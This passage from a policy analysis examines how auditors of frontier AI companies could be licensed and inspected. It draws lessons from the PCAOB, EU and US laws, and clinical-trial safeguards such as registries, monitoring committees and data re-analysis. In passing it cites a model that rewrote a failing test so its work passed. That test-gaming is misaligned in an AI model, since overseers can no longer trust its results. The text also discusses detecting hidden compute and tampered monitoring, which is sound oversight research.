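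The scheme worked very well. Inspectors had often criticized KPMG's auditing of banks' loan losses, but in 2016 they made no criticism of its work on the general allowance for those losses. They even praised the work as unusually good in two of the audits whose papers Sweet had reviewed. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements and found loan-loss deficiencies in six. The order does not explain how the PCAOB chose the ten, so the two sets of audits may not be comparable, but the results suggest that advance warning can make an inspection almost worthless.

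The PCAOB learned of the leak from KPMG. In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits, and Sweet warned some of the partners in charge of them. One partner became suspicious, and her concerns reached KPMG's management.

KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating by its staff on training exams (SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019)). The criminal cases failed after an appeals court narrowed the meaning of "property" in fraud law. The government conceded that it had not shown that the PCAOB's confidential information qualified (King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023)). By March 2024 courts had thrown out the convictions of Sweet, Holder and two others, and the government had dropped its cases against Wada and a senior KPMG partner (Bloomberg Government's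 *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024)). Holder had already served eight months in prison. A legislature that sets up an inspector for AI auditors should make leaking the inspector's plans a separate crime.

### Did inspections make audits better?

Since deficiency rates can't answer this, economists have looked at how investors behave. If investors trust a company's accounts, unexpected profits should move its share price more than if they suspect the numbers are false. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured this with a coefficient *b*:

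share-price reaction = *a* + *b* × earnings surprise

The surprise is the gap between a company's earnings per share and the typical analyst's forecast. The reaction is the change in its share price over the three days around the announcement, after allowing for normal price movements.

The PCAOB did not start inspecting every auditor at once, so the economists could compare companies whose auditors were inspected with companies whose auditors were not. They first compared US companies with large auditors to foreign companies that were also listed in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. After inspections began, *b* for the US companies rose by almost 20% relative to the foreign group, so a surprise that would previously have moved a share price by 1% now moved it by nearly 1.2%.

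Enron's collapse and other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley, which were coming into force at the time, could also have contributed to the increase. But the increase was not concentrated among former clients of Andersen, Enron's auditor, and it was stronger at companies exempt from one of the act's main new rules on internal controls. The economists also found a significant increase among companies with small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years. That comparison is more convincing because it doesn't rely on foreign companies and overlaps little with the act's other changes.

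Two of the three economists had held posts at the PCAOB, as a research fellow and an adviser, though it did not fund the study. A bigger limitation is that the study measures what investors believed and, unlike the Gujarat experiment, did not directly check the auditors' work. Investors may have been right to trust the accounts more, and Gipper and colleagues cite other research suggesting that inspections did change how auditors work. But inspections that achieved little could also have reassured investors. The evidence that inspections improved American audits is therefore encouraging but weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

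### What AI auditing could borrow

The most useful practice to copy from financial auditing is keeping working papers. Suppose METR had to keep a full record of its November assessment of Anthropic, and a public inspector had the right to read it, which is roughly the access the PCAOB has to financial auditors' work. The inspector could examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted and judge whether it supported a speed-up of about two, without publishing any trade secrets. The inspector would not need to run Anthropic's models, so the inspection would add little risk to their weights.

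A similar inspector for AI auditors would, like the PCAOB, miss evidence that a client had withheld from its auditor. If Anthropic had kept an important log from METR, METR's papers would not contain it. To find such gaps, an inspector would have to go into the AI company, and PCAOB inspectors have no equivalent power over an auditor's clients.

KPMG's experience suggests that auditors should lock their working papers when they sign the report. This matters even more in AI, where there are so few audits that an inspector might examine all of them, so auditors would expect their work to be checked even without a leaked list.

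Other parts of the system would be hard to copy. PCAOB inspectors compare each audit with detailed written standards that the profession has developed over decades. AI auditors have no agreed rule for how many ways they must try to draw out a dangerous ability before reporting that a model lacks it. An inspector who thought METR had tried too few ways would have little to cite beyond their own opinion, and METR might reasonably disagree.

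The small number of AI audits is also a problem. The PCAOB can review 64 of one firm's audits in a year, and it can identify the clients only by letter because there are thousands of listed companies. METR's full list of model evaluations has 15 entries. A deficiency rate based on a handful of audits would mean very little, and readers would quickly work out which AI company was "Developer A".

Finally, false accounts tend to come to light, because a company that reports money it doesn't have will eventually fail to pay someone. Enron lasted about two months after the Raptors collapsed. An AI model with a dangerous tendency that its auditor missed might run for years without causing visible harm, and the first sign of the mistake could be the accident the audit was meant to prevent.

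## Proposals for licensing and inspecting AI auditors

No public body inspects the auditors of frontier AI companies the way the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. A scheme to oversee them would have to specify who approves auditors, who chooses and pays them, who can re-examine their work, and who may read the evidence that a company redacts.

The White House accord leaves nearly all of this to the companies. Each one picks its own auditor, and the audit report goes to a committee of the company's own directors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in the accord allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Under the deadlines Stan lists, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due, so an auditor who starts on time may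 have no standards to audit against for the first month.

### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, examine their audits, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious violations. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

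Most of the proposed independence rules come from finance. The person leading an audit could not own shares in the audited company. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and keep consulting separate from auditing. Anyone moving between an auditor and a company, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would infer that the withheld information was unfavorable, as financial auditors do.

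Two of these rules fit the AI industry badly. One is the fee threshold. In other fields, a client that brings in more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. An auditor that earned equal fees from five frontier AI companies, with no other income, would get 20% from each. It would need seven such clients to bring each one's share below 15%, and there may not be seven. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to be higher for AI.

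Long cooling-off periods would also exclude many of the few people who understand the newest models. The proposed compromise is to let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, under a lead auditor without such ties. But a lead auditor who knows less than the subcontractor may have to rely on the subcontractor to judge what matters.

The paper also called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which companies don't pay their auditors directly. Under its deal with Accenture, Anthropic still pays. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain business if audits became routine but would also have to submit to the new inspector.

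### Four levels of assurance

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are easiest to compare by considering how an audit at each level would assess the model that rewrote a failing test.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one AI system, mostly prompting several versions of it, and relies heavily on the company's formal statements. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it would probably miss the rewritten test because the company's internal use of its models is usually out of scope. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that it costs $300,000 to $600,000.

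**AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Over several months, the auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents and interviews with staff from different departments. It reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. It can therefore catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, and would find the rewritten test if the sample included that night's log. The audit costs about $1 million or more. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included the interviews and internal records of an AAL-2 audit, but METR could not rerun any tests on the unreleased models.

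At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the auditor stays for years, with white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Automated systems monitor training runs as they happen. Someone other than the company pays for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The auditor could search all the company's logs for rewritten tests, but would still have to assume that nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

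At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to deceive it. The company's logs must make any later alteration detectable, and its chips must provide evidence of what they ran. Several independently chosen teams check the same claims, sharing no tools or suppliers that could fail together. They inspect data centres at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The paper compares this to verifying an arms-control treaty.

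One method at the upper two levels is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work its records account for. For example, 100,000 chips averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the records account for 95% of that, the unexplained 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations are too few to have trained a frontier model, which American bills define as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations. If the records account for only 60%, the unexplained 1.2 × 10²⁶ are enough. Even a 5% gap would be enough if it recurred in seven such periods. The calculation also fails if the company has chips that the auditor doesn't know about, which is why AAL-4 includes site visits.

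The January 2026 paper estimates that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Each audit report would have to state its level, so that a company couldn't present three weeks of prompting as a full inspection.

### What the law already requires

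The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. A company can go without an outside evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is generous, given how few auditors there are. The company chooses and pays the evaluator, and nobody licenses evaluators. But under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it could therefore re-examine an auditor's finding.

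American states have relied on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A company could comply by reporting that none did. The law does have a useful rule on redactions. A company that removes material from its published documents must describe and justify the removal as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted text for five years, so a later investigator could request it.

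New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Drafts of both laws would have required yearly independent audits, but legislators dropped the requirement. Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

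California also considered licensing private verifiers. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. It did not pass that year. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, has since promoted the same idea in Washington.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU already requires audits of large online platforms and search engines. Under its Digital Services Act, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The company chooses its auditor, but it can't choose a firm that sold it related consulting in the previous 12 months or keep the same one for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion on the company's compliance is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company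 has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations.

The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but it must send the full text and its reasons for the removals to the European Commission and its national regulator. Under a rule like this, Anthropic would have had to give a regulator METR's unredacted assessment without being asked.

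The first reports, many of them by the big accounting firms, came out in late 2024. They are long and public, and the Commission can investigate the same platform and reach its own conclusion, so readers can occasionally compare the auditor's findings with the Commission's. But nobody licenses these auditors or routinely inspects their working papers, and the platforms still decide whom to hire. The act also requires platforms to assess broad "systemic risks", such as effects on elections, which have no agreed measure. Auditors can confirm that a platform carried out an assessment much more easily than they can judge its quality, and AI auditors face the same difficulty.

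### Bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who would test the models.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. Its first version went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, that version would have required large developers to have an independent audit every year. The largest, about five companies, would also have had to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously, and the verifier would have had 72 hours to refer certain dangers to the government. The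 Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have reported every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI industry.

Fathom praised the July bill for licensing verifiers that compete with one another and for letting the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work proves unreliable in practice. Competition might weaken that threat, however. Under the earlier condition, V < qL, an auditor reports a damaging finding only if the client is worth less than the expected cost of exposure. If exposure costs the auditor its licence, it loses all its clients. With *n* clients of equal value, L is *n*V, and the condition becomes

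q > 1/*n*

An auditor with five clients would report a problem at one of them if the chance of being caught hiding it was above 20%. With two clients, the chance would have to be above 50%. With only one, the threat of losing its licence would never be enough, because the auditor would lose that client by reporting anyway. If several auditors shared five companies, most would have one or two clients each. Fines would help, and so would having the regulator assign auditors, since a company could not then punish its auditor by leaving.

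The July bill also gave the new regulator no budget and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The bill omitted whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. A revised version still uses independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have displaced parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

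Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private verifiers but would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Whether a company had broken the law could then depend on a figure like METR's "about twice as fast", and somebody besides METR and Anthropic would need to be able to check it. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

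Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Since a careless evaluator would have no licence to lose, it would risk little more than its reputation, and only if someone discovered the mistake.

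| Design | Who admits auditors | Who chooses and pays | Who can re-examine the work | Who gets the unredacted findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | The company | Nobody outside the company | A committee of the company's board |
| EU code of practice | Nobody | The company | The AI Office, through its own tests | The AI Office, if it demands them |
| Digital Services Act | Nobody, but the law sets independence rules | The platform | The Commission, if it investigates the platform | The Commission and a national regulator, automatically |
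| FRONTIER Act, July text | The government, by licence | The company | The government, which can revoke the licence | No general power to demand documents |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | The government | Congress and federal watchdogs | Government evaluators |
| AAL-3 audit | An accreditation body | Someone other than the company pays | An oversight body | The oversight body |

### Should governments do the testing themselves?

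A government tester does not depend on clients for fees. It can also draw on classified knowledge about nuclear or biological weapons that few private auditors are allowed to see.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts, to work out which audits governments should keep for themselves. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, the information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to verify. American aviation officials, for example, help to design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors.

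On this basis, the paper proposes that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public supervision would handle black-box tests and audits of a company's security and management. A public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited because Stein and colleagues looked at who does audits in other industries and did not measure whether the audits worked.

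Government testers are also vulnerable, most obviously to political pressure. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI) is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that its staff now report informally to a White House office after being asked to. An administration that has staked its economic record on AI might not welcome an alarming result, while one in a dispute with a particular company might be too eager for an alarming result about that company's models. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI much more power.

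A government can also abolish a body that it finds inconvenient. The Cyber Safety Review Board was set up in 2022 under an executive order to investigate serious hacking incidents. The department in charge dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of telecoms companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that a body created by statute is harder to close. Its leaders may still be easy to replace, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended agency officials' protection from removal.

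Secrecy is harder to solve, because some of what makes a government tester useful also makes it hard to check. If its evidence is classified, even an expert independent of the company can't read it. American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets, so a journalist's request for Anthropic's redacted figures would probably be refused.

For now, government testers depend on the companies' goodwill, much as METR does. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal right to demand access to a model. A company that disliked its findings could give it less time with the next model, so even a tester that charges nothing has something to lose by displeasing the company. A legal right of access would fix this more thoroughly than changing who pays for the testing.

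### What legislatures can demand

A legislature can sometimes get evidence that no regulator has a right to see. In the US, a congressional committee can subpoena documents, and refusing to comply can be a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a company on good terms with the administration may have less to fear. Congress is willing to use subpoenas against technology companies. Hashim and colleagues expect it to subpoena the board of the chipmaker Nvidia in an unrelated scandal over chips diverted to China.

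British select committees, such as the one that asked Anthropic for METR's full report, can formally order people to attend and hand over papers, but they have little power to punish a refusal. When the political adviser Dominic Cummings ignored a summons in 2018, the House of Commons found him in contempt but only admonished him. The committees' powers also don't extend outside the UK, and Anthropic may keep the unredacted report in California.

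In 2018 another British committee got round that limit to obtain internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. An American businessman who was suing Facebook had copies with him in London, so the committee sent an official to his hotel to demand them. He handed them over, and the committee published about 250 pages. Parliamentary privilege protected its members from being sued for doing so. A committee that received METR's unredacted assessment could likewise publish any part it thought the public needed, which gives Anthropic a reason to refuse even a confidential request.

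## How clinical trials let outsiders check results

Drug companies also ask the public to trust results based on confidential evidence. A drug's maker usually pays for the trial. Doctors record what happens to each patient, and those records stay closed to protect patients' privacy. Doctors who later prescribe the drug rarely see more than a journal article of a few pages. But a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the data, and over about fifty years regulators, journals and academics have found ways to check the published articles too.

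In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on depressed adolescents. In the trial, known as Study 329, 275 patients took paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. A 2001 article on the trial concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. In 2015, a team that had gained access to the patients' records concluded that it was neither safe nor effective for them.

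### Registering the plan

Before a trial begins, researchers write a protocol that names the primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the drug worked. If they could choose that measurement afterwards, they could measure many things and report whichever came out well.

The protocol for Study 329 named two primary outcomes and six secondary ones. The company's internal report compared the drugs with placebo on 28, as Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues found in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). If a drug does nothing, and each of 28 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one will do so is

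1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76

Outcomes measured in the same patients tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower than 76%, but still far above 5%. The only significant results in the 2001 article were on four outcomes that the protocol did not mention. According to the company's report, its staff chose these outcomes about two months before learning which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time to confirm this, but never received one.

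A public registry lets anyone compare a trial's published article with its original plan without seeing patients' files. Researchers enter their planned outcomes on a site such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which records the date of every change. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register before the first patient enrols. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford compared articles with plans for 67 trials that five leading journals published in late 2015. Registration had not prevented discrepancies. The team found some serious enough to write to the journal about in 58 of the trials, such as missing outcomes or new outcomes not declared as new. The journals published 23 of the letters.

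In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

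Because the switch was so complete, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some alternatives. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods, so a shift to tougher comparisons doesn't explain the fall. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in designing its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

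Their best evidence that it contributed is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose a trial's main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%.

Registries also help outsiders notice results that never appear, and without a registry nobody could count how many are missing. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that 36% of completed trials from 2007 had results on ClinicalTrials.gov. That is a poor record, although some of the other trials may have published results in journals, and the law did not require all of them to post results.

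An AI auditor could register a plan before getting access to a model. The plan would name the claim being tested, the model version, the number of attempts, the methods for eliciting hidden abilities, and the result that would count against the company. Readers would then know if a company withdrew from a joint assessment such as METR's early-2026 pilot, or if a planned check disappeared, as one did during METR's November assessment.

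Publishing the whole plan in advance would be a mistake, because a company could train its model to pass. An auditor could publish an outline and either leave the details with a third party until the audit ends or commit to them with a cryptographic hash. The plan also shouldn't stop auditors from following up surprises, since the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody thought to look for. Medical researchers label unplanned findings "exploratory" so that readers treat them as tentative until somebody tests them again, and auditors could do the same.

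### The committee that sees results first

Some trials run for years, and somebody has to watch for harm in the meantime. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, shouldn't know how the groups compare either, because it might be tempted to change the main outcome or stop the trial when the results look good. Large trials therefore often have an independent data monitoring committee, typically a few doctors and a statistician who play no other part in the trial. A separate statistician periodically gives the committee the results for each group, and it can recommend stopping the trial.

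Many more people might have died in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, without its monitoring committee. Doctors were widely prescribing encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can be fatal. In 1989 the committee saw that patients on the drugs were dying more often than those on placebo, and the trial stopped using the drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

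Checking results repeatedly during a trial raises the chance of a false positive. If a committee checks a worthless drug five times, and each time accepts a result that luck would produce 5% of the time, it has about a 14% chance of declaring a difference at some point. Committees therefore usually ask for much stronger evidence early in a trial than at the end.

A monitoring committee can also catch a misleading announcement. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large American trial. The committee had seen more recent data, and told the company and US officials that the figure looked out of date. The government institute that had helped fund the trial made the concern public within a day, and on 25 March, three days after its announcement, AstraZeneca gave a slightly lower figure of 76%. By contrast, METR's objection to Anthropic's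 "not yet by a factor of 2" became public about three months after Anthropic's report.

However, outsiders can't check the committee itself. The sponsor often appoints and pays its members, their meetings are confidential, and the sponsor can reject their advice. A committee makes it harder for a company to hide or alter a result, but readers have to trust the committee too.

In an AI audit, such a committee would receive the auditor's findings before the company saw a draft. It would keep that first version, compare it with the published report after the company had redacted it, and say publicly if the report gave a different impression. The committee that will get Transluce's unredacted findings on OpenAI could do some of this, but it isn't independent because it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board.

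It would also be harder to withhold results from an AI company than from a drug company. The AI company can rerun the tests on its own model, and it may be able to log every prompt if the auditor works on its servers. It should also be told of a serious danger immediately, just as a monitoring committee has to speak up when patients are dying. It would still be useful to withhold the auditor's written conclusions from the company until the committee has stored a copy that the company has not influenced.

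### Rats, clinics and raw records

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, and its clients used many of them to persuade regulators that their products were safe. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) describes what went on there, using company documents and testimony from lawsuits. Rosner and Markowitz have both been expert witnesses against Monsanto, the laboratory's largest client, so they are not neutral, but much of their evidence consists of the companies' own memos.

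A laboratory assistant testified that loose rats roamed the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged ones. Some dead rats had decomposed too far for their tissue to be examined, and staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. The assistant watched Paul Wright, the head of the toxicology laboratory, make up animal weights where records were missing. Wright had come from Monsanto in 1970 and returned there in 1972.

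Monsanto also edited the conclusions. In 1975 the laboratory sent the company a draft that described one of its PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and the laboratory agreed. The government received the revised version, and a reader could not have known from it that the wording had changed.

The fraud began to come to light in 1976, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies. In 1983 a court convicted Wright and two others of fraud in a case centred on an antibacterial ingredient for soap. By then the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides based on the laboratory's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

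RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* traces the American rules on good laboratory practice, in force since June 1979, to this case and to similar problems the FDA found elsewhere. Under the rules, a laboratory must keep its raw data, with a name and date on each entry, and can't erase the original when it corrects a mistake. A quality-assurance unit separate from the study's staff checks the work, and government inspectors can read the records. A determined forger can still cheat, but must now fabricate a consistent set of records for every rat.

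The FDA also inspects clinics that test drugs on people. Its inspectors may compare a doctor's notes in the hospital file with the figures the doctor sent to the sponsor. In fiscal year 2013, the agency made 644 of these inspections and gave about 2% of them its worst grade. When a site gets that grade, the agency usually ignores its data when judging the drug.

Medical journal articles seldom mention the problems that inspectors find in clinical trials. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 resulting articles mentioned what the inspectors had found. Timing seldom explains the omission, because for 59 of the 78 articles the inspection had ended at least six months before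 publication. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the problems.

The FDA gave its worst grade to eight of the 16 sites it inspected in RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, and judged the whole study unreliable. The article on the trial did not mention these findings. In another trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function, and the first dose of chemotherapy killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but none of the articles on that trial mentioned the fraud or the death.

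Seife's 57 trials can't show how common misconduct is, because the inspection documents covered about 600 trials and the FDA had blacked out so much that Seife could identify only 101. Practice may also have improved since. The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction* reports that a journal retracted an article on Amgen's drug Tavneos after the FDA's findings.

The FDA's inspections protected its own decisions, but doctors kept reading results that the agency had rejected. If an inspector of AI auditors reported only to a government department, the public could likewise keep reading audits that the inspector had discredited. Attaching each inspection finding to the audit's entry in a public registry would help, because anyone who looked up the audit's plan would also see any finding that its records were unreliable.

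For an AI audit, the raw records would be the full transcript of every test, the model version and settings, the scores, and the runs that crashed. An inspector could pick a number in the report and trace it back to the transcripts, which are closer to the raw data than the working papers a PCAOB inspector reads. Faking data would be easier than it was at Industrial Bio-Test, because a language model can write thousands of plausible transcripts in an afternoon. The inspector would so want to compare the auditor's records with the company's own server logs, much as the FDA compares a doctor's figures with the hospital file. That would expose an auditor who had skipped the tests, unless the company was helping to cover it up.

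### A second analysis in a locked room

None of these measures gives a second team the data on each patient, which it needs to decide for itself what the evidence means. The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project arranges access to such data when companies are willing to share it. Its first case concerned a bone-growth product that the device maker Medtronic sold for spinal surgery, after critics accused company-funded researchers of underreporting its harms. Medtronic gave Yale its trial data and paid for the work, and Yale chose two university teams to analyse the data separately. The teams reported in 2013, and neither found that the product left patients meaningfully better off than an ordinary bone graft. Johnson & Johnson later let the project decide who may use the company's trial data. Approved researchers typically work on a secure server, from which they can take their results but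 not the patients' records.

The team that re-analysed Study 329 had a harder time. In June 2013 it asked GSK whether the company planned to correct the article, and GSK indicated that it did not. After negotiation, GSK gave the team access to about 77,000 pages of anonymised patient forms through a remote desktop. The team could view the pages but not print or download them, and the work was so slow that effectively only one person could do it. The team reviewed the forms of 93 of the 275 patients, mainly those who had dropped out. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

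Le Noury and colleagues' figures on whether the drug worked matched the company's. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. That 1.6-point gap could easily be luck, and the protocol had set four points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. So the dispute about benefit was only about which outcomes should count, and a public registry could have settled it years earlier.

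The harms were different, because there the numbers themselves changed. The company had filed most suicidal events under "emotional lability".

| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article of 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Re-analysis of 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The re-analysis also counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs, and two of its cases, one on imipramine and one on placebo, are only possible cases. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might classify a few patients differently. They also acknowledge that some of them first came together because they doubted the article, which is why they coded the events without knowing which treatment each patient had taken. GSK maintained that the article reflected the honestly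 held views of the investigators who wrote it.

The journal attached no formal warning to the article for another ten years. It added one in September 2025, weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed the suit, Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports.

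Study 329 is an extreme case, and the evidence on how often re-analysis overturns a result is mixed. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014) found 37 published re-analyses, of which 13 (35%) implied a different conclusion about which patients, or how many, doctors should treat. But entirely independent researchers did only five of the 37, and a re-analysis that confirms the original result is probably harder to publish. Many of the re-analyses also used different methods or defined the outcome differently, so a new conclusion did not always mean that the original was wrong.

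For *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) requested the data from 37 trials published in two journals that require authors to share it. They got usable data for 17, repeated the original analyses, and fully reproduced the results of 14. Of the other three, two contained errors that did not change the conclusion, and one did not describe its methods well enough for the analysis to be repeated.

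That is reassuring about the 17 trials, but the 20 without usable data may have been worse. The files were also mostly clean tables, so a wrong label such as "emotional lability" would already have been in them, and repeating the calculation would have reproduced the mistake. Le Noury and colleagues found the extra harms by going back to earlier descriptions and to the patients' forms. In the forms they read for 31 paroxetine patients, they counted 159 adverse events, while the company's list had 136.

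Promises to share data have not achieved much by themselves. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) looked at 487 trials in three leading journals. Of these, 334 included a statement that data would be shared, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 surgical trials from before a sharing policy with 65 from after it and found no link between the policy and actual sharing. *The academic impact of Open Science* reports that even when data are available, other researchers rarely use them to check the original result. Such checks take a lot of work and bring little credit.

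An equivalent room for AI audits would hold the auditor's transcripts, scores, code and notes. A public body or university would run it and choose a second team to check the audit. The company could check material for trade secrets before it left the room but could not veto the team's conclusions. For METR's November assessment, the second team could recalculate the benchmark scores under its own assumptions about task difficulty and read the redacted reasons behind METR's estimate of AI's share of the speed-up. The team would not need access to the models, since METR had none.

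Study 329 and the sharing studies suggest some practical requirements for outside checks. The room needs search tools and space for several people, because access that only one person can use is close to a refusal. The second team should see transcripts as well as tables of scores. Somebody also has to commission and pay for the work, as Yale did with Medtronic's money, or the data will probably go unread.

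### Where AI differs from a drug

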